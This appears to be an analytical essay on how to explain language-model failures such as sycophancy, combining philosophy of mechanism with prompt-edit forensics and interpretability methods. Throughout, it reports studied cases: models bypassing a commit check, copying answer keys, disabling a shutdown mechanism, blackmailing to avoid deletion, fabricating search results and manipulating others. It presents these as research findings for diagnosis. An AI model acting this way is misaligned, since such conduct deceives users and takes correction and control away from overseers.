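Elliott Sober argued in *The Nature of Selection* (1984) that natural selection does not explain why an individual organism has the traits it has. If a classroom admits only children who can read at third-grade level, the admission rule explains why everyone in the room reads at that level. It does not explain why any particular child does, which depends on how that child learned to read. Similarly, a herd of antelopes is fast because predators catch the slow ones, but an individual antelope is fast because of its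 genes and growth.

Karen Neander objected in 1988 that Sober had overlooked cumulative selection. A complex organ such as the eye takes many mutations, and selection affects how likely the later ones are to occur in an animal that can build on the earlier ones. Suppose a share f of a population carries the first mutation, and the second occurs in a share u of births, independently of the first. The chance that a given birth combines an inherited first mutation with a new second one is then about

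f × u.

If selection raises f from 1 percent to 90 percent, the combination becomes 90 times as likely. Selection therefore helps explain how new traits arise as well as why they persist. Sober replied that this was still a fact about populations. A particular animal has good eyes because of the genes its parents passed on, and selection did not change those genes in that animal.

Gradient training is more like teaching a child to read than like admitting one who already can. It works on a single network, and each step changes that network's weights:

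new weights = old weights + (step size × g),

where, in reinforcement learning, g is a direction that the training program computes from the model's answers and their scores. With different scores, g would have been different, and this same network could have ended up with different habits. The individual antelope has no such dependence on selection, in Sober's view. So his limit does not carry over to gradient training, and what training rewarded can help explain why one particular model is sycophantic.

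I don't think the analogy between training and natural selection holds even if every step creates a new network, so that training produces a line of descendants instead of changing an individual. The reward would still shape each descendant, because a gradient step goes in a particular direction because of the scores. Mutations do not tend to occur because they would be useful, and selection only sorts the results.

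Suppose a developer trains five versions of a model and releases the one that test users like best, which is also the most sycophantic. The users' preference explains why the released model is sycophantic, but not how that version became sycophantic. The same limit applies to the market pressures that Rahwan and colleagues describe, such as when rivals copy a successful trading program.

Part of Neander's argument also applies within reinforcement learning. The training program can score only the answers a model produces. If a model never agreed with a mistaken user, it could not be rewarded for agreeing, so something else must produce the first agreeable answers. They might come from pretraining text or be a side effect of rewarding another trait, such as politeness. But once reward has made mild agreement common, stronger agreement may appear more often and be rewarded too, so a model could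 move from "you may be right" to "yes, it's Sydney".

### How much "mechanistic" should cover

Ayonrinde and Jaburi define mechanistic interpretability as the study of explanations of neural networks that meet four conditions:

- Model-level: the explanation concerns the network itself and leaves out the surrounding system of sampling procedures and tools.
- Ontic: it cites things that really exist. They give the example of a pen that supposedly fell off a desk because the aether pushed a bottle into it. This fails because there is no aether.
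- Causal-mechanistic: it goes step by step from cause to effect without gaps. Correlations, general laws and purposes do not qualify.
- Falsifiable: evidence could show it to be wrong.

"The model agreed in order to please the user" explains the behavior by its purpose, so it fails the third condition as it stands. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also exclude propositional interpretability, which tries to determine what a system believes or desires, because they do not consider it causal-mechanistic. Reading a model's chain of thought fails the first condition.

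None of the four conditions covers training, because the goal set for the field is an explanation that matches the network's own activations layer by layer. A rater's choice from months earlier is not an activation in any layer, so it cannot be part of that match, however much it helps explain the sycophancy.

They are strict mainly because two explanations can predict the same outputs while describing different algorithms, and only a comparison with the network's internal steps can show which is right. They also want a boundary clear enough for researchers to discuss what particular methods can achieve. They do not regard work outside it as inferior, and expect that reading chains of thought could be useful in practice. They say the restriction to the network alone partly reflects how the field happened to develop.

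They acknowledge a limitation of this approach: "Though models may think, only systems behave". This matters a good deal for evaluation gaming, because a model that copies from an answer key may do so over many steps, opening files with tools and writing out its reasoning. An explanation of the network's next-token probabilities would cover only part of that process.

Williams and colleagues also want to find causal mechanisms inside networks, but they think it misleading to contrast this with studying behavior. They take up Bechtel's advice to look "down" at a mechanism's parts, "around" at their organization and "up" at the larger setting in which the mechanism works. An attention head that copies a word from the prompt might contribute to quotation, translation or sycophancy, and investigators can't tell which without seeing how it affects the model's behavior. Representations also depend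 on how they relate to something outside the network, so nobody can tell what they represent by looking only inside. *Comments on William Bechtel's “Looking down, around, and up”* (2009) suggests that a system's internal organization may be so closely tied to its surroundings that researchers have to consider both together.

The two sides are closer than their definitions suggest, because Ayonrinde and Jaburi also require a representation to affect what the model does, which an experimenter can check only by observing behavior. They differ more over whether there is one right description. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that each network has a unique underlying explanation, although how precisely researchers need to describe it depends on their purpose. Williams and colleagues doubt that a network has one true decomposition and would have researchers choose among several by how well each supports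 understanding, prediction and control.

Williams and colleagues argue for using behavioral evidence and for studying several levels of mechanism, but neither brings in training history. A more natural case for including it comes from neuroscience. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) lists development and synaptic plasticity, which is change in the connections between nerve cells, among the mechanisms that neuroscientists study. Rabiza likewise counts backpropagation, the procedure that calculates how a small change to each weight would affect the error, among the activities of a network's parts during training. Training has parts, activities and organization, so it is also a mechanism, but it produces a different phenomenon. It produces a network with a habit of agreeing, which then gives the agreeable answers. Developmental interpretability, which He and colleagues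 list as a separate research direction from mechanistic interpretability, studies how networks learn in order to find out what they compute.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition of "mechanistic" should cover only interpretability accounts. A motive account could qualify only if somebody identified the internal states that serve as the belief and the aim, and traced their effects through the network. Williams and colleagues' view should also cover accounts of how the network works within a larger system, such as an agent with tools. Training-data and incentive accounts count as mechanistic only if training itself counts as a mechanism and the accounts describe its steps. For example, "Raters liked agreement, so the model agrees" doesn't explain how the raters' preference affected the model. An investigator would have to show which comparisons raised the reward model's scores for agreement, and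 how training on those scores changed the network.

It seems best to keep the narrow definition for the research field and to use "mechanistic explanation" in the broader sense that includes training. Researchers can reasonably define a field by its methods, but a developer with a sycophantic model needs to know more than she can learn from those methods. Even if she found every attention head involved in the Sydney answer, she wouldn't know whether the next training run would produce it again.

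## Testing causes and motives by changing the situation

The easiest way to test an explanation of a failure is to change what the model reads and run it again. This doesn't require access to the network's weights or training data, so researchers outside the developer can do it too. Singh, Kroiz and colleagues (2026) used this method in *Model Incrimination* to investigate why models do things that look malicious. They also call such work model forensics, and it is meant to identify innocent explanations as much as malicious ones.

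Suppose a company catches its coding model deleting the code that monitors it. If the model was only trying to make the program faster, a filter that holds destructive commands until a person approves them should be enough. If it meant to escape monitoring, it would look for a way around the filter, and the company would need stronger and more expensive safeguards. The companion post, *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, calls a bad action misalignment if the model knew the action violated the user's intent and took it anyway, and a mistake if the model caused harm without realizing it. The post says that when people have looked closely at alarming behavior in published work, they have mostly found a benign explanation.

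The Sydney answer looks the same whether it is misalignment or a mistake. On these definitions, it is misalignment if the model knew that the capital was Canberra and that the user wanted the truth, and a mistake if the model believed the user.

### From a transcript to a tested hypothesis

An investigation starts with the chain of thought because it can suggest explanations that nobody would have guessed. Anthropic once found Claude Opus 4.5 making up web search results after testers had planted false, defamatory material about the company among the real ones. The model seemed to be deceiving its user, but a closer look showed that it had taken the material for a prompt injection, an attempt to smuggle instructions into text that a model reads, which it had learned in training to ignore. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher, argues that even a monitor that correctly answered every yes-or-no question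 about a model would not replace a readable chain of thought. In this case, an investigator who had never thought of prompt injections would not have known to ask about them.

The next step is to find rival hypotheses that predict different results. In the Sydney case, the user could add that he would be glad to be corrected. A model that agrees in order to please him should then agree less often, while one that treats his confidence as evidence should agree about as often as before. The investigator could also have him write, "My atlas says Sydney, but I doubt it." A model that tries to please him should say Canberra, while one that weighs evidence might still lean towards Sydney.

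The investigator then runs the original and edited prompts many times and compares the failure rates. If the rates are p₁ and p₂, with n runs of each version, the standard error of the difference between them is

√[(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / n].

Suppose an edit halves a failure rate from 13 to 6.5 percent. With 30 runs of each version, the standard error of the difference is about 7.6 percentage points, which is more than the difference. The difference would need about 160 runs of each version to reach twice its standard error, a common threshold for taking a result seriously. A drop from 65 to 35 percent would pass that threshold with 30 runs of each.

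Investigators can also keep the first part of a transcript and resample the rest. If keeping one more turn makes the failure much more likely, something in that turn probably contributed to it. In a long transcript, they can find the turn by repeatedly halving the stretch they are searching.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, automated most of this. Their system samples 30 responses to each prompt, and one model looks through them for unexpected behavior. An AI agent then runs 5 to 15 experiments on each behavior it investigates, and a separate judge scores how well the results support the agent's explanation. In one case, a model apparently made a coding error because the names of a function's parameters misled it. That explanation implies that renaming the parameters should prevent the error, which the agent can check. Karvonen and colleagues trust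 the measured effects of the edits but do not treat the written explanations as established, because many probably omit something or are partly wrong. (Giving another model tools that read the network's activations did not help it predict those effects.)

### Kimi and the blocked commit

In the coding task, Kimi K2 Thinking bypassed a check in 13 percent of runs, against its instructions. The check was blocking the commit because of type errors, such as text where a program expects a number. Kimi's chain of thought often included remarks such as "Fixing the errors would be a lot of work".

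Singh and colleagues suspected that Kimi was avoiding effort. If so, the rate of workarounds should gradually fall as Kimi was given fewer errors to fix, and it did. Another possible explanation was that Kimi mistakenly thought it should leave the errors alone. If so, it should sometimes have recommended doing that when the researchers asked about the situation in the third person, but it never did.

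These results fit laziness, but they don't fully rule out other explanations. Fewer errors also make the job easier to finish, so a model that doubted it could fix them all might show the same gradual decline. What a model says when questioned may also differ from what guides it during a task. In the replays described in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, the model often continued an attack even though, when asked separately, it said the attack would harm a real person.

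A workaround chosen out of laziness would be misalignment only if Kimi also knew that the developer would disapprove. A model that knew this might try to hide what it had done. The researchers therefore let Kimi choose between a narrow review of its work, which would miss the workaround, and a broad one, which would expose it. Kimi never chose the narrow review more often after a workaround than after fixing the errors.

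They concluded that the laziness was real and found no substantial evidence of misalignment. But they warned that they could easily be wrong, because Kimi might have suspected a test, misunderstood the choice, or been willing to cut corners but not to cover it up.

How much the negative result should count depends on how likely the test was to expose a model that knew it was doing wrong. Call that probability s. If an investigator starts out thinking it equally likely that Kimi knew and that it didn't, and the test never raises a false alarm, then

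P(Kimi knew | no concealment found) = (1 − s) / (2 − s).

If s is 0.9, the probability falls from 50 percent to about 9 percent, but if s is 0.2, it falls only to about 44 percent. Nobody knows s for this test, but researchers could estimate it with a model organism, here a model trained to cut corners knowingly and hide it.

Singh and colleagues tried a related check of their methods on a task in which a model repays a friend. They instructed one model to send the money to an email address that differed from the friend's by one letter. For comparison, they edited an innocent model's transcript, changing the spelling of the address throughout so that this model also appeared to send the money to the wrong address. A sound investigation should incriminate only the first model.

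### What else an edit changes

In the shutdown case, Gemini disabled a mechanism meant to stop it. Rajamanoharan and Nanda then made one edit, ranking the shutdown instruction above finishing the math problems, and Gemini no longer resisted. A model trying to preserve itself should still have resisted at least some of the time.

This result is good evidence against a drive for self-preservation strong enough to override a clear order. It is weaker evidence against a mild preference for continuing, because a clear order might overcome such a preference. The edit settled which instruction had priority, but it may also have made the order to allow shutdown more forceful. An investigator could separate these effects by making the order more forceful without ranking the instructions. If Gemini still resisted, the ranking made the difference.

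In another case, Singh and colleagues asked Kimi to write a prompt that would make an older model, GPT-3.5, better at math. They gave Kimi a set of problems to check its progress, and it often copied their answers into the prompt. It stopped copying them when it had to write down after every turn whether it was at risk of doing so. Singh and colleagues concluded that Kimi had been showing poor judgment rather than cheating. But a model that was knowingly cheating might also have stopped, because the required note could have led it to think that somebody cared about this and might be looking.

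These errors violate Woodward's condition that an intervention may affect the outcome only through the factor it is meant to change. The companion post describes two other common errors. First, an edit may remove only part of its target. For example, an investigator might delete the user's opinion from the last message but miss an earlier message that also states it. Second, a factor may seem to have no effect because another factor is enough to produce the behavior by itself.

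Even an irrelevant edit can change what a model does. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) interrupted a model's reasoning at 240 points, added a sentence and made the model choose an action. A neutral sentence that named no action changed the model's preferred action in 9.6 percent of cases. An investigator should therefore compare a meaningful edit with both the original and a neutral edit of similar length.

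Sometimes the original set-up distorts the result. Hopman and colleagues studied models that blackmailed people who were about to delete them, which looks like self-preservation. The prompt included an instruction to consider what the models' situation implied for their ability to keep pursuing their goals. Removing that instruction cut Claude Opus 4.1's blackmail rate from 86 to 18 percent. In *How to design environments for understanding model motives*, Kroiz and Singh warn that a test can be contrived in many ways. They think a good test doesn't push the model towards the bad action and leaves it a legitimate way to do the task.

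### When the stated reason is not the main cause

Aditya Singh and Gerson Kroiz also studied a model, Kimi K2.5, whose behavior seems to have had several causes at once. They asked it to improve an email seeking investment in a company. The company's files included a legal review revealing that its main client, a government agency in Myanmar, used the company's product to surveil an ethnic minority. Kimi added a warning to the email in 65 percent of runs. It never added one when the researchers replaced the surveillance content with something mundane.

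They then removed possible reasons for the warning one at a time. Taking out the ethical content lowered the rate to 35 percent, a drop about three times as large as from any other single edit. Edits aimed at legal concerns or protecting investors each lowered it by roughly 10 points. Only a combination of edits brought it down to about 3 percent. Moving the client from Myanmar to Sweden had no effect by itself, but it lowered the rate once several other reasons were gone. Anyone who tried that edit only on the original prompt would have wrongly concluded that the country didn't matter.

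Changing the email's recipient complicated the ethical explanation. Kimi disclosed the problem in 88 percent of runs when writing to the company's board, but in only 29 percent when writing to a reporter, 23 percent to a regulator and 11 percent to landlords. A model motivated only by the victims' rights should have been at least as willing to tell the regulator as the board. Singh and Kroiz think the recipient's financial stake in the company also mattered.

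Asking Kimi why it acted, or counting the reasons in its chain of thought, would have pointed to the wrong main cause. Kimi's explanations included many motives at once, and ethics was not the most common, even though the ethical content had the largest effect on what Kimi did.

Auction experiments provide similar evidence in a simpler setting. In a sealed second-price auction, the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, so the best strategy is to bid what the item is worth to you. *Engineering Simplicity* (2026) reports on twenty changes to the instructions that language models received before bidding. Telling a model to be risk-averse increased how often its reasoning mentioned risk by 70 percentage points and moved its bids an average of $1.51 further from the item's value. But across the changes the researchers compared, better bids did not come with more of the language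 meant to indicate understanding, nor did increasing that language reliably improve bids. A model's stated plan did predict the direction of that particular bid. So a model's reasoning can be informative about a single decision but a poor guide to why one set of instructions works better than another.

Macar and colleagues tested the reasoning behind blackmail more directly and found that sentences about self-preservation had a negligible effect on how often models resorted to it.

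Models may become better at explaining themselves. Karvonen and colleagues trained two models to predict how edits to a prompt would change their own behavior. Both became substantially better at predicting whether removing a hint would change their answer to a question, even though the training included no examples with hints. This is a narrower skill than correctly explaining one's reasons, and the researchers' attempts to train the broader skill had weaker, mixed results.

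Investigators can also be too quick to believe that a model was confused. A commenter on *Why did my model do that*, a forum post about this work, welcomed the experiments but thought a benign reading was inaccurate for OpenAI's o3. The commenter also advised against extrapolating from one model to another, and expected reasoning models to get away with seeming confused more often in future. One of Singh and Kroiz's findings supports the advice about extrapolation. They traced one case of deception by DeepSeek R1 to a wish to stay consistent with earlier behavior that the researchers had written for it, and did not see this in the other models they studied.

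### What a motive explains

Saying that Kimi bypassed the check because it was lazy is circular if the only evidence of laziness is that it bypassed the check. Singh and colleagues avoid this circularity by defining motives as "simple, easy-to-describe factors" that help explain a model's behavior across different contexts. They compare their view to the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, which means treating something as if it had beliefs and desires because this helps predict what it will do. *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly studies motivation through what models report and how they behave, without addressing whether they experience anything.

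On this definition, an explanation that cites a motive has to predict something beyond the behavior that suggested it. If Kimi takes shortcuts in a tedious task because it is lazy, it should also take them in other tedious tasks, and take fewer when there is less work. A motive can also turn out to be narrower than it first appears. Singh and colleagues found that Gemini 3.5 Flash often cheated at puzzles and that telling it to stop had little effect. But most of the cheating disappeared when the model played against a human, so a general willingness to cheat describes its motive poorly.

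According to a broader theory about motives, almost any goal gives an AI system a reason to protect itself and acquire resources. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, uses a design that can test this theory. It varies twelve features of a situation and estimates how much each affects the rate of unauthorized behavior. Six of them, such as a threat to the model's continued operation, should affect that rate if the model is trying to protect itself or acquire resources.

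Some broad motives, such as a general tendency to manipulate, may not exist. Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026), in *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, tested six models in six environments and ranked the models in each by how often they manipulated others. The average correlation between the rankings in different environments was 0.055, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation, so a model's rank in one environment was almost no help in predicting its rank in another. The causes of manipulation also varied. Instructions and binding incentives mattered most when models could gain by misrepresenting what they would do, and the difficulty of the task mattered most when they could gain by misrepresenting a fact. Calling a model manipulative would therefore be a bad explanation of its behavior in any of these environments, though a narrower motive might explain it better.

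Several motives can also fit the same behavior in many situations. *Information-theoretic Distinctions Between Deception and Confusion* (2025) contrasts a model that conceals its real goal with one that has drifted to a goal its developers did not intend. The two often look alike from outside, but they need different remedies. An investigator can tell them apart only by finding a situation where they would act differently. A capable model that is hiding its goal would probably act on it only where it had an innocent excuse.

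Jack Lindsey, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, raises the deeper objection that a language model may be "split-brained", with one belief at one token position and a different belief at another, whereas we usually assume that a person who knows something knows it throughout an action. One circuit might drive a behavior while another represents a negative judgment of it. It is also unclear how much a model's behavior reveals about the assistant character it presents to users, since the underlying network may influence the text in ways that are not part of that character. If Claude blackmails somebody in a test, that may not mean the character is unethical in general.

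Singh and colleagues hope that their definition of a motive largely avoids this difficulty. It does for laziness, because "lazy" can be a useful summary of what Kimi does even if nothing unified in the network corresponds to it. The definition helps less with distinguishing misalignment from a mistake, because that depends on what the model knew when it acted. If one part of Kimi's network represented the developer's disapproval and another part produced the workaround without using that information, there may be no single answer to whether Kimi knew. Finding out whether this happened would require examining the network's activations during the task.

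## Finding the parts of the network that produce the failure

Changing the prompt can show that the user's opinion makes a model say Sydney, but not how the opinion gets from his message into the answer. To find that out, an experimenter has to change the network's activations while it runs. Experimenters commonly do this in three ways.

Activation patching copies an internal state from one run into another. Suppose a model says Canberra when the user gives no opinion and Sydney when he gives one. The experimenter records the activations in the first run, then repeats the second run and overwrites the activation at one place with the recorded one. If the model now says Canberra, the difference at that place helped produce the wrong answer. Ablation removes a part's contribution, for example by setting an attention head's output to zero. Steering adds a chosen direction to the residual stream,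 as Vennemeyer and colleagues did to induce agreement and praise separately.

### From whole layers to single heads

The coarsest kind of patch replaces everything the network has computed at one layer. *When Truth Is Overridden* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a large collection of exam questions, with a wrong opinion from the user added. On average, the models agreed with that opinion 63.7 percent of the time. In Llama-3.1-8B, copying one layer from a neutral run into the run with the opinion cut agreement by 36 percent. Copying in the opposite direction raised agreement to 47 percent, even though the neutral prompt contained no opinion.

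The patch replaced the output vector of the model's thirty-second and last layer. After that layer, the network only converts the vector into probabilities, so replacing it is almost the same as replacing the answer. The patch would have worked in both directions whatever mechanism had produced the answer, so it is weaker evidence than it seems.

Wang and colleagues' logit lens measurements are more informative. The logit lens applies the network's final step to the residual stream at an earlier layer, which shows the answer the network would favor if it stopped there. Without a stated opinion, Llama's preference for the correct answer grew from about layer 16. With one, the wrong answer became dominant at about layer 19, and the correct answer never built up a strong lead. The opinion seems to have kept the correct answer from emerging, although Wang and colleagues describe it as overriding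 what the model has learned. If the network had settled on Canberra and then switched to Sydney, there would be stronger evidence that it knew the correct answer. Still, the logit lens detects only information that is already in the form of an answer, so the network may hold the correct answer in some other form.

Wang and colleagues found that whether the user claimed to be a beginner or an expert hardly affected the answer, and that the internal states for the two kinds of user largely overlapped. They concluded that models do not encode expertise, which probably goes too far. They compared the states at the last layer, which mostly carries information for predicting the next token. An earlier layer might represent the user's expertise even if this doesn't affect the answer.

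Chen and colleagues looked at earlier layers and single attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B. They asked many science questions, including the one about helium and hydrogen, in three versions: a plain prompt, a deceptive one that adds the user's wrong opinion, and a label-swapped one with no opinion. In the helium example, the model's answer changes from D to B in both altered versions. A part of the network that matters in both probably helps fetch the answer, while one that matters only in the deceptive version has something to do with the opinion.

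The study included a question only if the model answered it correctly unaided, still chose the right answer after every swap of letters or texts, and gave way to at least one wrong opinion. Llama gave way at least once on 32.8 percent of the questions it clearly knew. The study therefore describes what happens when the model gives way, but does not explain why it held firm on the other two thirds.

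To measure a patch, they use logits, the raw scores that the network gives to tokens before converting them into probabilities. In each run they subtract the logit of the new answer, B, from that of the original answer, D. They then calculate

normalized logit difference = (patched − target) / (plain − target),

where "target" is the run that receives the patch. Suppose the difference is 4 in the plain run, −2 in the deceptive run and 1 in the deceptive run after patching. The result is (1 − (−2)) / (4 − (−2)) = 3/6 = 0.5, so the patch has undone half of the opinion's effect. It has also restored the correct answer, since a positive difference means that D is ahead of B again. A value of 0 would mean that the patch did nothing, and 1 that it undid the whole effect.

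Chen and colleagues first patched the residual stream at the last token of the prompt, one layer at a time, copying from the plain run. In the label-swapped run, patching Llama had almost no effect up to layer 16 and a large one from layer 17, where the network retrieves its answer (layers are numbered 0 to 31). In the deceptive run, the effect began at about layer 12. The layer-by-layer patches therefore show, as a patch at the last layer could not, that information about the user's opinion reaches the last token several layers before the network retrieves an answer, in a form that the logit lens does not detect.

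Chen and colleagues then patched one attention head at a time and found two groups, which they call opinion heads and answer-retrieval heads. The opinion heads are before layer 17. They had an effect in the deceptive run, but its size correlated only weakly with their effect in the label-swapped run (0.26). The answer-retrieval heads are from layer 17 on. Those with a large effect in one run tended to have a large effect in the other (a correlation of 0.85), as one would expect of heads that retrieve answers in general.

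Probes, which are simple classifiers trained to predict some property from activations, supported this division. When the prompt contained an opinion, probes on the opinion heads' outputs could predict the user's answer but could not predict the correct answer well. Probes on the answer-retrieval heads could predict whichever answer the model was about to give.

### What removing the heads does

Agreement started at 100 percent because the model gave way on every selected question. The table shows how far agreement fell when Chen and colleagues patched the opinion heads at the same time, and how accuracy changed when they ablated heads one at a time.

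| Model | Last layer before answer retrieval | Agreement left after patching opinion heads | Largest gain in accuracy with the opinion present, from ablating one head | Largest loss in accuracy without an opinion, from ablating one head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16 | 13.5% (4 heads) | 44 points | 6 points |
| Mistral-7B | 17 | 18.6% (10 heads) | 16 points | 4.9 points |
| Gemma-2-9B | 27 | 23.0% (10 heads), 13.1% (20 heads) | 17.8 points | 5.3 points |

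In Llama, ablating a small set of heads together removed most of the sycophantic agreement and barely affected accuracy on plain questions. More heads carried the opinion in the other two models, so the claim that a few heads cause sycophancy fits Llama better than language models in general.

Ablation is less precise than patching because setting a head's output to zero removes everything the head does. A patch changes only the part of the output that the opinion affected, since the plain and deceptive runs differ only in the opinion. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) warn in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that a single attention head can have several unrelated functions. Chen and colleagues therefore checked accuracy on plain questions after each ablation.

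That check misses one likely kind of damage. The plain questions contain no opinion, so they don't test how the model responds when the user is right. A model without its opinion heads might ignore a correct hint on a question it could not answer alone. Chen and colleagues also don't mention ablating an equal number of randomly chosen heads from the same layers, which would help test whether almost any damage there makes a model less responsive to opinions.

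Their tests of other prompts are more convincing. They repeated the patching on three kinds, and each time 8 of the 10 strongest early heads in Llama were the same as before. The first kind used TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions that the model answers in its own words. In the second, the user gave his opinion only after the model had answered correctly. In the third, he described his answer without naming it, for example calling hydrogen "the lightest and most abundant element, forming the bulk of stars". The heads therefore don't just copy a letter or a word from the prompt.

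These overlaps are very unlikely to be due to chance. Layers 0 to 16 of Llama contain 17 × 32 = 544 heads. If the ten heads for each setting were a random sample of these, two settings would share about 10 × 10 / 544, or 0.2 heads, on average.

When the user only said he didn't think the answer was right and asked, "Are you sure?", the overlap fell to 4 of 10, and the correlation between the heads' effects in the two settings was only 0.27. Some heads worked against the correct answer under this kind of pressure but not when the user named an answer. Probes could read the correct answer from several of these heads, so Chen and colleagues think the heads suppress it. Four shared heads is still far more than chance would give, so the two mechanisms probably have some parts in common. This result also rests on fewer models, because Gemma abandoned its answer on only 0.8 percent of the questions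 it could answer correctly, which left 12 usable examples. Even so, a developer who ablated the opinion heads might fix the Sydney answer and still have a model that abandons Canberra when a user asks whether it is sure.

Chen and colleagues also tested what the opinion heads pass on by copying a head's output from one trivia question into an unrelated one. If the head carried an answer such as "hydrogen", that answer should have become more likely in the second question. It did for the answer-retrieval heads, but the opinion heads had only about a fifth of the effect. The opinion heads seem to carry something more like a pointer to the answer the user prefers, which makes sense only in its original prompt.

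In Llama, the opinion heads write a pointer to the user's answer into the last token's residual stream. From layer 17 onward, the answer-retrieval heads retrieve the answer the pointer refers to instead of the correct one. The largest gap in this explanation is that nobody has shown what the later heads compute when they use the pointer.

### Whether the heads are parts of the mechanism

Cutting the power to the computer would also stop the model from agreeing with the user, but the power supply isn't part of the mechanism of sycophancy. Craver's 2007 book gives a test for components, called mutual manipulability, that checks whether changing the component changes the behavior and whether changing the behavior changes the component. The power supply fails the second check because making the model sycophantic doesn't affect it. The opinion heads seem to pass both, since ablating them reduces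 agreement, and getting the model to agree by stating an opinion changes their output.

*Constitutive relevance, mutual manipulability, and fat-handedness* (Baumgartner and Gebharter, 2016) argues that the requirement that changing the whole must change the part has a logical problem. Its example is the mimosa, a plant that folds its leaves when touched. Cells at the base of the leaves release potassium, lose pressure and collapse, and the leaves fold. Suppose a botanist touches the plant to find out whether changing the folding changes the release of potassium. Craver's test relies on Woodward's conditions, which allow her touch to affect the potassium only through the folding. But the folding consists of the potassium release and the other steps, so she cannot change it without changing at least one of them directly. The same is true of any other way of making the leaves fold.

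A proper intervention on a whole is therefore impossible, so if components must pass the test, nothing is a component of anything. Most philosophers of mechanism reject one way out, which is to say that wholes and their parts cause each other. Baumgartner and Gebharter instead propose using the problem as evidence. If every way of changing the whole also changes some of its parts, the best explanation is that the parts make up the whole.

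In 2021, Craver, Glennan and Povich, in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*, accepted that nobody can intervene on a whole to change its parts, but denied that scientists try to. When a biologist taps a roundworm on the head and it backs away, she intervenes on the input, the tap, and observes the output, the retreat. To be a component is to lie causally between the two. On their revised account, she can establish that a neuron does so with three experiments:

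- She silences the neuron and taps the worm, and the retreat changes or fails.
- She stimulates the neuron without tapping the worm, and it retreats.
- She taps the worm and finds that the neuron is active while it retreats.

They also require that the activity she artificially produces or prevents be of the same kind as the activity a tap produces, and of similar strength.

For the opinion heads, the input is the user's statement and the output is the wrong answer. Ablating the heads while the user states an opinion corresponds to silencing the neuron, and the probes correspond to recording from it. The stimulation experiment is missing, because Chen and colleagues copied from the plain run in all their tests of the heads' effect on agreement. That experiment would copy the opinion heads' outputs from the deceptive run into the plain run of the same question. If the account is right, the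 model should then answer hydrogen even though nobody suggested it. Wang and colleagues did copy in this direction, but only for the entire last layer.

Baumgartner and Casini (2025), in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*, object that the new account turns the relation between a whole and its parts into ordinary causation. In their view, the phenomenon is the way the output depends on the input. Tapping the worm changes the input, but changing the phenomenon would mean rewiring the worm's nervous system. They also point out that the new criterion can show that something is a component but not that it isn't one.

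The first objection matters more to philosophers than to an engineer, who can use a causal chain from opinion to answer no matter what she calls its links. The second affects her directly, because Craver and colleagues admit that their experiments, like the original test, can miss parts that have a backup. If she ablates a head and sees no change, she has not shown that the head plays no role.

A part of the network can lie between the user's opinion and the model's answer without being specific to sycophancy. The answer-retrieval heads lie there, for example, but they do the same job when the model answers correctly. They belong in a full description of how the model came to say hydrogen, but they are less useful for explaining why it said hydrogen rather than helium, because the model would have used them either way.

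### Why steering proves less than it seems to

Adding a direction to the residual stream may make a model sycophantic in a way that never occurs naturally. So the matching condition also rules out the common argument that, because adding the direction causes sycophancy, the direction is how the model normally produces it.

Craver and colleagues give two examples of such a mismatch. Suppose that tapping a worm makes a neuron fire in bursts, and an experimenter makes the worm turn by driving the same neuron with a steady 80 pulses per second. Both the tap and the experimenter "activate" the neuron, but they produce different firing patterns. In the other example, a light brush makes a neuron fire faster, and extreme stimulation makes it fire so fast that it dies. The neuron's death under extreme stimulation isn't evidence that a light brush can kill it.

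Steering replaces the residual stream h with h + αw, where w is the direction and α sets the strength. Suppose the component of h along w is about 1 in neutral conversations and about 3 when the model is sycophantic without steering. In a neutral conversation, an α of 2 then raises the component to about 3, a value the network normally reaches. An α of 20 raises it to about 21, which the network may never reach otherwise, so the resulting agreement is weak evidence about ordinary conversations.

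Staying within the natural range isn't quite enough either, because a direction that made the word "yes" more likely would increase agreement even if the model's usual sycophancy arose in another way. Makelov and colleagues warned in 2023 that an intervention inside a network can switch on a dormant pathway, so that the resulting explanation misdescribes how the network normally works. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) recounts the reply by Wu and colleagues, who said among other things that an explanation found this way still lets people predict and control the network. This is a fair defense of steering as a way to control a model, but prediction and control aren't enough for an investigator who wants to know why the model said Sydney to one particular user.

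The most useful control is to remove the direction in conversations where the model is already sycophantic without steering. If agreement falls, the model was probably using that direction. A second control, steering with random directions of the same length, shows how much of the effect comes from disturbing the network at all. Vennemeyer and colleagues' test with common misconceptions comes closer to the first control than their main experiment does, because the model already endorsed about half of the false claims. Researchers face the same difficulty when they steer a model to stop treating a situation as a test.

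### Many explanations can fit one network

Even careful interventions may fail to identify a single explanation. Méloux, Portet and colleagues tested this on networks so small that they could try almost every possibility. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

They first looked for circuits, meaning subsets of the network's neurons and connections that compute XOR correctly by themselves, and found 85. For each circuit, they then listed the ways to assign every neuron a logical operation, such as AND or OR, that matched the neuron's activations. They found an average of 535.8 ways per circuit, for a total of 45,543.

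They also worked in the other direction, starting from two algorithms for XOR and searching for neurons that could stand for each algorithm's intermediate steps. The first algorithm checks whether at least one input is 1 and whether the inputs are not both 1, and outputs 1 if both conditions hold. The second checks for "A but not B" and for "B but not A", and outputs 1 if either holds. A match counted as perfect only if changing the neurons always had the effect that changing the corresponding step would have. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm, so by this standard the same network computes XOR in two different ways.

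As the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons, the median number of explanations found by starting from circuits rose from 38 to 910,000. Fewer than 2 percent of the trained networks had exactly one perfect match between an algorithm and a set of neurons. Preferring the simplest explanation did not narrow the candidates to one.

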